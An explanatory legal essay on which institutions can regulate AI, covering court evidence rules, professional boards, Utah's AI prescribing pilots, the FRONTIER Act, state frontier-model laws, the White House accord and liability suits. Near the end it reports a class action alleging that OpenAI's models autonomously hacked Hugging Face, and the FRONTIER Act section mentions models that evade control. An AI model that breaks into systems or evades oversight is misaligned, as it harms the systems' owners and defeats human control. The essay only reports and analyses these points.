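In late 2026 Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. It attributed this to the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin wrote that the federal proposal "did not survive its public comment period". That is true of the published text, but the committee kept studying the revised version after the comment period closed.

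Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to AI output. The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, and its existing exceptions would help judges decide which AI output to admit. The committee had doubted that hearsay law fits AI, because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, which is impossible with software.

### What court rules can and cannot reach

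Courts have power over what people file, what evidence judges admit and how lawyers behave. They can fine a lawyer over an invented citation or refer the lawyer for discipline, and bar associations also issue ethics opinions. Courts cannot use these powers against a chatbot's maker merely because a lawyer relied on the chatbot.

A court can give orders directly to an AI developer that is a party to a lawsuit. In May 2025, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs while newspapers and authors sued it over copyright. The order affected many users with no connection to the case, but the judge's authority came from the need to preserve possible evidence in that lawsuit, and the duty to keep new logs ended later that year.

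Evidence rules can also influence developers indirectly. Under the committee's draft note to Rule 707, a judge would consider whether independent evaluators had tested a system and whether the opposing side had access to it. A company that wanted to sell facial-recognition software to the police would therefore have a reason to allow such testing. It could refuse and still sell the software, but prosecutors might then be unable to use the results at trial.

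The Supreme Court could not go much further under the Rules Enabling Act. For example, it could not exclude all evidence from an AI model unless the developer had first shown that the model could not help anyone build a biological weapon. That test has nothing to do with whether a facial-recognition match is reliable. The rule would use the courtroom to regulate the release of AI models, which is not a matter of procedure or evidence.

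State supreme courts face a similar limit despite their wider powers. Their authority over the practice of law might extend to a company that sells legal advice from a chatbot, but not to how developers build general-purpose models. A judge in a liability suit can make a developer pay damages or change a product, but the duty the developer broke comes from a statute or negligence law, not from the court's rulemaking power.

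## Bar associations, medical boards and AI in licensed professions

A professional regulator's rules on AI apply to everything its members do at work, while a court's rules apply mainly to the cases before it. A state bar or medical board typically licenses practitioners, disciplines those who fall below its standards, and acts against anyone who practises without a licence.

The disciplinary powers of professional boards work well when a licensed professional uses AI. If a doctor copies a chatbot's mistaken dose onto a prescription, the medical board can decide whether the doctor acted competently and, if necessary, suspend the doctor's licence, without needing authority over the chatbot. If the chatbot gives the same dose directly to a patient, the board can do much less. The developer has no licence to suspend, and a board normally has no power to make the developer test or change its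 model. The board's main option is to allege that the developer is practising medicine without a licence, and that charge does not depend on whether the dose was correct.

### What an ethics opinion can do

The American Bar Association is a voluntary body that does not license lawyers. In July 2024, its ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. Robinson+Cole's *American Bar Association Issues Formal Opinion on Use of Generative AI Tools* lists the duties the opinion covers, including competence, confidentiality, honesty towards courts, supervision and fees.

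Under this advice, lawyers must get a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. If a lawyer who bills by the hour spends 15 minutes instructing a tool and an hour checking its draft, the lawyer may charge only for an hour and a quarter, even if writing the draft by hand would have taken longer.

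The opinion interprets the ABA's Model Rules, which are only a template. Each state's supreme court or another state authority adopts the rules that bind the state's lawyers, often with changes to the template. Like the European standards bodies' documents, the Model Rules gain legal effect through a public authority.

If a lawyer in Ohio pasted a client's medical records into a public chatbot, any disciplinary charge would have to be based on Ohio's own confidentiality rule. Disciplinary authorities could cite ABA Formal Opinion 512 as persuasive authority because it interprets a similarly worded rule, but the lawyer could argue that the opinion was wrong, and the Ohio Supreme Court would make the final decision.

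Bar regulators in California, Florida, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania have issued their own opinions or guidance on generative AI, according to Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*. There is little reason to doubt their authority, because they are explaining existing duties to people they already regulate.

### Legal software and unlicensed practice

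Every US state restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers, with some exceptions, but the definitions of legal practice vary and are often vague. Courts commonly ask whether someone has applied the law to a particular person's situation. Under that test, a book on avoiding probate is not the practice of law because it gives every reader the same advice. Software that asks about the user's circumstances and produces a document is harder to classify.

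A Texas committee that polices unlicensed legal practice sued the maker of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that used customers' answers to fill in wills, leases and other forms. In *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology* (1999), a federal judge agreed with the committee that the program amounted to practising law and banned its sale in Texas. The state legislature responded within months by excluding software from the definition of legal practice if the product clearly states that it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice. An appeals court then cancelled the ban.

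On 4 March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago. According to Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, former Nippon employee Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against the company in January 2024 and later regretted the terms. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her to challenge the settlement and helped her draft the papers. The complaint lists 21 motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements, followed by a new lawsuit, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. PYMNTS reported that Nippon wants the court to declare that OpenAI broke Illinois law on unauthorised legal practice.

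In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. Saying that ChatGPT is not a lawyer does not help much, since the rules on unauthorised practice apply to non-lawyers. OpenAI also argued that Nippon should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT to file bad motions, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). This argument is better because Dela Torre had a right to represent herself, she chose what to file, and the court could penalise her for frivolous motions.

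But if ChatGPT read her settlement and told her she had grounds to reopen it, it did much more than a book does. Quicken Family Lawyer only filled in forms, and a court still found that this counted as practicing law under the Texas law of the time. The judge does not appear to have ruled on OpenAI's motion as of early December 2026.

A win for Nippon would be a clumsy way to regulate chatbots. OpenAI cannot qualify as a lawyer in Illinois, so it could comply only by stopping ChatGPT from answering some kinds of questions. It would have to withhold correct answers as well as wrong ones, including from people who cannot afford a lawyer. A legislature could instead require warnings, testing or compensation for bad advice, but a body that enforces licensing law generally cannot.

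### Garfield AI

England and Wales restrict legal work more narrowly. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, only authorised people may carry on certain "reserved" activities, such as conducting litigation, but anyone may give legal advice. A company therefore does not need a licence to offer a chatbot that explains contracts. The Solicitors Regulation Authority can authorise firms as well as individuals, so it can authorise and regulate a company that sells AI legal services.

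In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, which it described as the first purely AI-based firm it had approved. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Before approving it, the SRA asked how the firm would check its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system cannot suggest case law, because language models are prone to inventing it, and it takes each step only with the client's approval. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

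Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* describes a television programme that compared Garfield, an AI law firm, with a trainee solicitor on a builder's claim for £4,500. The trainee took four hours, which would have cost £1,080 including tax. Garfield took less than ten minutes and charged £120. The trainee's supervisor, who did not know who had written which documents, preferred the trainee's because they contained more information, but the builder said he would choose the AI.

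In June 2026 Garfield announced its first court win, a £7,000 award to a freelancer, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026). A barrister presented the case at the final hearing, as Foot Anstey's *Garfield AI's first court victory* notes.

### *Mazur* and who conducts litigation

A few months after the SRA authorised Garfield, a dispute about a human employee cast doubt on how much litigation work a firm could delegate. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys had hired another firm to recover fees from two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. The employee running the case, Peter Middleton, was not an authorised solicitor, and Mazur and Stuart objected that he was conducting litigation illegally.

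The Solicitors Regulation Authority concluded that Middleton had not carried on a reserved activity without entitlement, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. But a regulator's view of who needs a licence does not bind a court, and in September 2025 a High Court judge, Mr Justice Sheldon, held that neither working for an authorised firm nor being supervised by a solicitor entitles someone to conduct litigation.

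The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives appealed because many of its members do litigation work without being authorised to conduct litigation. The Court of Appeal ruled in its favour on 31 March 2026 in *Julia Mazur and another -v- Charles Russell Speechlys LLP, and others*. The court held that an unauthorised person may carry out litigation tasks on behalf of an authorised person who keeps responsibility for them, in which case the authorised person is the one conducting the litigation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal confirms unauthorised individuals can lawfully perform tasks* notes that such delegation requires "proper direction, management, supervision and control".

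LexisNexis (2026) observed that the ruling left "conduct of litigation" without a settled meaning. It also noted Lady Justice Andrews's warning that an unauthorised person who really runs a case commits an offence. The insurance broker Marsh lists work done before a claim begins among the tasks the court thought unlikely to count as conduct of litigation.

Before the appeal, Garfield's founder, Philip Young, argued that the High Court's decision did not affect his firm. He said that software is not a "person" under the Act and so cannot conduct litigation, and that a solicitor checked every document before it went out. The first reason is not enough, because if the software is not conducting the litigation, someone else must be, and that person or firm needs authorisation. The second is much stronger, and the appeal ruling supports it, although that case concerned human staff.

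If Garfield grows, it will be harder to show that a solicitor controls the work. In late 2025, Young was the only solicitor checking documents. He said he would hire more if necessary, but he also planned to add automated checks. A solicitor who reads every claim form plainly controls the work. One who reads a small sample of thousands may still do so if the claims are simple and the system reliably refers unusual ones to the solicitor. But a court could decide that a solicitor who never intervenes is in charge in name only, and that no authorised person is conducting the litigation.

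Young estimated that 70% to 80% of Garfield's demand letters led to payment or some other resolution before litigation. Those cases may never involve a reserved activity.

### Utah's power to relax licensing rules

Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* explains that most US medical and pharmacy laws assume a licensed human writes a prescription. Utah legislators created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it make temporary exceptions. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended in 2026, allows a "regulatory mitigation agreement" under which a company may use AI "despite a law or rule" that might otherwise prevent it.

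Under the Act, the head of the agency that enforces the rule must also sign the agreement. For medicine, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The agreement must specify the scope, the safeguards, what the company tells consumers and what it reports. It can last at most 12 months, with up to two extensions of a year each. The office can end it at any time for any reason.

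This delegation gives officials a much firmer basis than most of the federal agencies had in earlier disputes. A challenger could argue that legislators should not let officials set statutes aside, but the time limits, eligibility criteria and required second signature make the delegation easier to defend.

The office signed its first prescribing agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. The AI then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew only medicines on a list that excludes controlled substances, and it cannot change a dose.

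In October 2026, Nolla Health's AI began writing new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month. The AI may prescribe only certain creams and gels, and must refuse or refer children, pregnant patients and severe cases.

In both pilots, doctors check less as the AI proves itself:

| Physician review | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
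|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | Every renewal, until the AI has handled 250 in that group of medicines | Every prescription for the first 100 patients |
| Afterwards | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, under the original agreement | Every prescription up to the 500th patient |
| By sample | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | A regular sample |

Doctronic originally needed only 250 patients in total to leave the first stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tightened this requirement so that experience with blood-pressure pills, for instance, does not count towards antidepressants. The office adds in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that pilots like Nolla's start with two independent doctors approving each prescription. To advance, the AI must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a reason to stop.

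Under Schedule A of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the Division promises in return not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also promises not to discipline a doctor who has no direct contact with the patient for unprofessional conduct merely for relying on the AI and being the named prescriber.

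That second promise is hard to reconcile with the office's public assurance that the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched". Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, but the regulator has given up its usual means of holding that doctor accountable for it.

Patients can still sue, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms of service. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not worked out how to divide responsibility between a doctor and an AI company, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

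### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the office to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It also disputed that renewals are routine, arguing that a doctor renewing a prescription may need to adjust the dose, notice a new drug interaction or stop a treatment that no longer works. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the request.

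The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It said that practising doctors had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI had to ask about the matters the board raised, and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. It also noted that the board serves "in an advisory capacity" and suggested that the board's members had sidestepped the state's open-meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting.

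The state was right about its authority. The Act requires the office to consult relevant agencies, the Division, which holds the licensing power, had signed the agreement, and the board could not veto it. The state's answer on safety was convincing for the first stage but less so for the later ones, when the AI sends renewals to pharmacies before any doctor has seen them. The office has since begun presenting proposals to a working group of board members before it approves them.

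### The boundary with the Food and Drug Administration

Utah can waive only its own rules. States have traditionally regulated the practice of medicine, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices. Federal law defines a device broadly enough to include software intended to diagnose or treat disease. An AI that examines a patient's answers and prescribes a drug does a doctor's work, but it is also a product that a company sells.

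In 2016, Congress exempted software that supports a health professional's decision from the definition of a device, provided the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Doctronic can at least argue that its AI qualifies while a doctor approves every renewal. That argument largely disappears once the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, because it is no longer supporting anyone's decision. The same software could therefore become a device when it moves from one stage of Utah's pilot to the next.

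Nolla's position is weaker still if its AI examines photographs of a patient's skin, because the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images.

A second federal rule allows pharmacists to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer them. To meet this rule, Utah's pilots put a licensed doctor's name on each prescription. It is uncertain whether a name is enough when the doctor has not seen the case. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the House in January 2025, would let an AI count as a practitioner if both the state and the FDA had authorised it.

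The Utah office says its agreements do not interfere with the FDA's jurisdiction. That is correct, but it also means the agreements do not protect a company if the FDA decides that its product needs federal clearance. As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have taken a public position on either pilot.

### When a board shuts out a competitor

Utah's medical board could only object, but in many states, boards run by practitioners can themselves act against an unlicensed service, which exposes them to antitrust law.

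Six of the eight members of North Carolina's State Board of Dental Examiners were practising dentists. Dentists in the state earned good money from whitening teeth until kiosks and salons began doing it for less. When dentists complained, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers, the board sent at least 47 letters telling the newcomers and their suppliers to stop. Many warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. State law did not say whether whitening counted as dentistry, and the board did not ask a court to decide. The newcomers left the market, and the Federal Trade Commission charged the board with unlawfully restricting competition.

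State bodies are often immune from federal antitrust law. But in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that a board controlled by active members of the profession is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must not be active in the market, must review the substance of the board's decisions, and must have the power to veto or change them. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the board should be immune simply because it was a state agency.

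Suppose a medical board made up mainly of practising doctors receives complaints from dermatologists about an AI acne service that charges $4.99 a month. The board writes to the company and to app stores, warning that the service is illegal, and no state official reviews the letters. North Carolina's dental board did much the same to teeth-whitening businesses, and the AI company could sue the medical board under antitrust law.

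A board that loses immunity can still win the case, because the company would have to show that the board had unreasonably restrained competition. The board could reply that the service was breaking a valid licensing law, and evidence of injured patients would help to show that the board was not simply protecting doctors' incomes. A general claim that cheap medical care is dangerous would be less persuasive, because courts are wary of the argument that competition itself harms the public.

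The board could avoid most of the risk by asking a court for an injunction, so that a judge decides whether the AI is practising medicine. Alternatively, an independent state official could examine the evidence and approve or reject the ban. Disciplining one doctor for careless use of AI would rarely carry the same risk, because it doesn't change the rest of the market.

The same reasoning applies to bar associations. A rule on legal software adopted by a state's supreme court is the state's own act and is immune from antitrust suits, but a letter from a committee of practising lawyers may not be. The North Carolina State Bar and LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, had disputed for years whether the company was practising law. A few months after the dental decision, LegalZoom brought an antitrust suit against the Bar for more than $10 million. In a settlement that October, the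 Bar let LegalZoom stay in business, and the company agreed to have a local lawyer review its templates and to tell customers that the forms do not replace a lawyer's advice. The state legislature wrote similar terms into law in 2016.

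## Which bodies have authority to make AI safety rules

Medical boards, courts and defence officials can regulate AI developers only through something else they control, such as licences, lawsuits or contracts. A legislature can regulate developers directly or give an agency the power to do so. Governments can also get developers to accept safety rules by buying from them or by asking for promises. In the United States, the main options are:

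| Rule-maker | Source of power | What it can require | Main legal limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | The Constitution, mainly its power over interstate and foreign commerce | Almost anything, including a licence before release | Constitutional rights, and loose limits on delegation |
| State legislature | A state's general power to govern | Safety plans, audits, incident reports | Preemption, free speech, burdens on interstate commerce |
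| Government as buyer | Procurement statutes and contracts | Conditions on what it buys | Procurement law and constitutional rights |
| Parties to a voluntary accord | The developer's consent | Whatever the developer promised | Often nobody can enforce the promise |
| Court in a liability suit | Negligence law and statutes | Damages, sometimes a change to the product | The plaintiff must prove a legal wrong, and usually harm |

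### What Congress would have to write

If Congress delegates power over AI to an agency, the Constitution requires Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This requirement is easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for giving the executive too much discretion only twice, both times in 1935. A greater risk with vague wording is that a court will uphold the statute but decide that it does not cover what the agency did. Congress can reduce that risk by naming AI models as the subject, listing the agency's powers, and stating their limits and when the agency may use them.

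The FRONTIER Act does most of this. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer's duties grow with its size:

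- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model. It must also tell the government about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual outside audit.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a government-licensed verification organisation, which reports on its safety measures at least every six months.

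A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, license the verification organisations and decide which changes to a model need a new assessment. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls this rulemaking power "narrow". The under secretary would have no power to approve models before release. Large developers would have to register, but registration means filing information and paying a fee.

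A developer would find it hard to argue that these rules went beyond the statute. A challenge to the under secretary's appointment might be stronger. The Secretary of Commerce would choose this official, but the Constitution requires the president to appoint the most senior officers with the Senate's consent. The government could answer that the under secretary is not one of those officers because the Secretary supervises the position. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about a health task force in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025).

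The bill's precision also creates a gap. The under secretary may raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less computation than that, so the bill might miss some highly capable models. (The clause on changing the threshold also refers to "subsection (l) of section 2", which does not exist. A court would probably read it as the twelfth definition, but Congress should correct it.)

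The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber as of early December 2026. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that one sponsor wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills since the start of the summer, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

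### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The model must threaten to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

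The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and let it fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, which could last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, see the evidence and get a decision within 30 days. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave Anthropic none of these protections when he restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. But the bill would allow court review too late. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary had issued a final one. Lutnick's restrictions lasted 18 days, so under the bill he could have imposed and lifted them before any judge could decide whether he had followed the statute.

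The bill would also make section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick said he was concerned that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. A future secretary could cite the same concern, argue that it is a different kind of risk from those section 8 covers, and use export law again. The secretary would not need that argument for a model below the 10^26 threshold.

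Even these detailed definitions leave room for dispute. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available". Anthropic argued in June that other public models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5, and it could make the same argument under the bill. But a separate exclusion for public information covers only sources "other than a foundation model", which suggests that a rival chatbot's answers might not count as public.

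### A vague clause and a clear one

Suppose Congress wanted to give the Secretary only a power to halt a dangerous model. A vague clause might read:

> The Secretary may take any action the Secretary considers appropriate to protect the public from unsafe artificial intelligence.

A clear clause might read, in outline:

The Secretary may order a developer to delay, limit or suspend the release of an AI model. The Secretary must first find in writing that the model would substantially help someone carry out an attack likely to kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, that its safeguards do not reliably prevent this, and that no milder order would be enough. The order expires after 14 days unless the Secretary has shown the developer the evidence, heard its reply and renewed the order. The developer may challenge any order in court immediately. This power does not extend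 to a general licensing requirement.

Either clause would improve on the Device Safety Board's 1936 statute, because nobody could argue that Congress had not meant to cover AI. They would give different results in other disputes:

| The Secretary's order | Vague clause | Clear clause |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a model that gives working instructions for a biological weapon | Probably authorised | Authorised if the evidence supports the findings |
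| Suspend a model whose political answers the Secretary calls unsafe | Arguably authorised, though free speech would be a strong defence | Not authorised |
| Require a licence for every new model | Probably not authorised, because a court would expect clearer words for so large a power | Not authorised |
| Suspend a model that criminals use for thousands of small frauds | Probably authorised | Not authorised, because no single attack is large enough |

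The vague clause has one advantage in court because the words "considers appropriate" expressly give the Secretary discretion, which judges still respect after *Loper Bright*. But a developer could not predict what the Secretary might order, and the Secretary could not be sure which orders would survive a legal challenge.

The fraud example shows the drawback of the clear clause. Congress could reduce it by adding large-scale fraud to the list, or by letting the Secretary issue regulations adding new types of harm that are as serious as those already listed. That would keep the clause up to date without letting the Secretary suspend a model for any reason.

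### Proposals for licences or a new agency

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require the most powerful developers to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before releasing them. In the previous Congress, a Senate bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and cloud computing services.

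A more modest bill would give the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation a statutory basis. The House Science Committee approved it in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Congress already requires official approval for new medicines, nuclear power stations and airliners, so it has the power to license AI models. A developer challenging a licensing law would more likely argue that it restricts speech in advance. In 1999 a federal appeals panel accepted that argument against export licences for encryption source code, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. A licensing law would be easier to defend if approval depended on the dangerous tasks a model helps people perform rather than the opinions in its output.

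### State laws on frontier developers

States can regulate frontier developers without a delegation from Congress, as California and New York have done. The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states, so a state legislature can pass any law unless the federal constitution, its own constitution or a valid federal law forbids it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. Frontier developers must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

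The new office needs authority delegated by the legislature because it is an agency. In 2014 New York's highest court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks, ruling that the city's health board had made a policy choice that belonged to the elected council. A developer could use the same argument if the office imposed duties that the legislature had not chosen. California reduced this risk by letting a state department recommend changes to its law's main definitions but leaving the decision to legislators.

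State AI laws face other constitutional limits, including a rule that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. That decision makes it harder to attack SB 53 merely because it affects how companies elsewhere develop their models.

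Laws that require disclosure are more vulnerable to free speech challenges. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that California probably could not make social media companies explain how they define subjects such as hate speech. Reports on weapons tests or stolen AI model weights are more factual, so California has a better case for requiring them.

Congress could also preempt these state laws, and unlike the agencies named in Executive Order 14365, it would not need authority from an existing statute. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois measure, SB 315, as targets. But states could argue from the word "new" that duties already in force survive, so Congress should say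 whether they do.

### The government as a buyer

An agency can put safety conditions in a contract because a company does not have to sell to it. For example, the agency could refuse to buy a model until independent testers had tried to make the model help with a cyberattack. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to require truthfulness and ideological neutrality in the language models they buy. The office did this without asking Congress for a new law.

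Federal procurement law limits the president to setting policies for economical and efficient purchasing, and courts disagreed about whether this covered President Biden's vaccination rule for contractors' staff. A rule requiring developers to test the model an agency is buying would fit the law much better than one requiring them to test everything they make.

The Constitution also restricts what the government can demand in return for its money. In *AID v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that American groups receiving funds to fight HIV abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. By the same reasoning, an agency could probably specify how its own chatbot answers questions but could not make the developer endorse a political position.

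### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). It provides for four layers of control, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The companies also promised to work to stop their models from hacking other systems, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

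The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed some with the government's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- **By 31 December 2026:** each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** each company must have minimum internal standards for those controls. It must also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

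Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but that is weak evidence of safety. A company could meet the deadline by hiring one on 31 December, even if the auditor never finished a report, because the agreement sets no date for finishing. Each company also chooses its own minimum standards. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, criticised the agreement for leaving companies free to define their own oversight.

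The accord also states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Without a statute, such a board could advise companies but not give them orders.

### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

A company can usually break a voluntary promise without legal penalty unless doing so violates a contract or a law. An agency could write the accord's terms into its contracts with the six companies, then withhold payment or end the contract if a company broke those terms.

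Consumer law is another route. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor checks its models and none does, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the statement as deceptive. The claim "we have hired an external auditor" would be much easier to prove deceptive than a promise of "robust internal controls". Investors could sue over a similar false statement if it led them to buy the company's shares and lose money.

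The most direct way to make companies keep their own promises is by statute. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that violates its published safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million. If OpenAI put the accord's commitments in its California framework, the state's attorney general could enforce them even though the White House cannot. A cautious company would have a reason to leave them out.

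In a September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked Trump to make public the voluntary framework under which the government reviews new models before release. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has followed the framework.

### Liability suits

Courts can set safety duties even if no legislature or agency has acted. Under negligence law, a company that fails to take reasonable care must generally pay for the harm this causes. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm that radio forecasts would have helped them avoid. Few tugs then carried reliable radios, but a federal appeals court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI developer that omitted an inexpensive safeguard, even if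 its competitors omitted it too.

Statutes on other subjects can also apply to AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a class action against OpenAI over an incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI violated a California law on unauthorised computer access, and argue that the AI's acting autonomously is no defence. If the plaintiffs win, other developers will have a strong reason to contain their agents more carefully.

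A court can decide only the case before it, usually after someone has suffered harm. The plaintiff must prove that the developer's conduct caused the harm, which may be difficult if a criminal misused the model. A disaster could also cost more than the developer can pay, and the threat of damages does little to deter a company that expects to go bankrupt anyway.

A federal statute can also limit such suits. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Supreme Court held that states could not use federal common law to make power companies cut their emissions, because Congress had given that job to the EPA. The FRONTIER Act would probably leave most negligence suits against developers in place, since it preserves state laws that apply to everyone. But it would protect licensed verification organisations from almost all liability for catastrophes, including those caused by careless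 assessments.

### The disagreement over strict limits

Defenders of strict mandate limits argue that elected legislators should make the largest decisions about AI, and that officials with vague powers will abuse them. Events in 2025 and 2026 give them good evidence. Five months after the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, the president told agencies to look for other ways to displace those laws. Hegseth announced a boycott of Anthropic, and the government later admitted that no statute allowed it. A power that courts mistakenly grant to a president is also very hard to take back, as Gorsuch argued in the tariff case.

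Critics answer that legislatures are too slow for AI. Duball reported that in September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in a House task force report that was less than two years old. The critics argue that if Congress cannot pass a law before its own research goes out of date, agencies need the freedom to apply older statutes to new dangers.

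Defenders of leaving AI rules to legislatures can point to the TikTok law. In March 2024, the House passed a bill requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban, eight days after the bill's introduction. It became law in April, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it the following January. California and New York have also regulated frontier developers. But the TikTok bill dealt mainly with one foreign-owned company, and members of Congress agree much less about AI safety. The critics are right about the delay, though it does not follow that an agency should use a power Congress never gave it.

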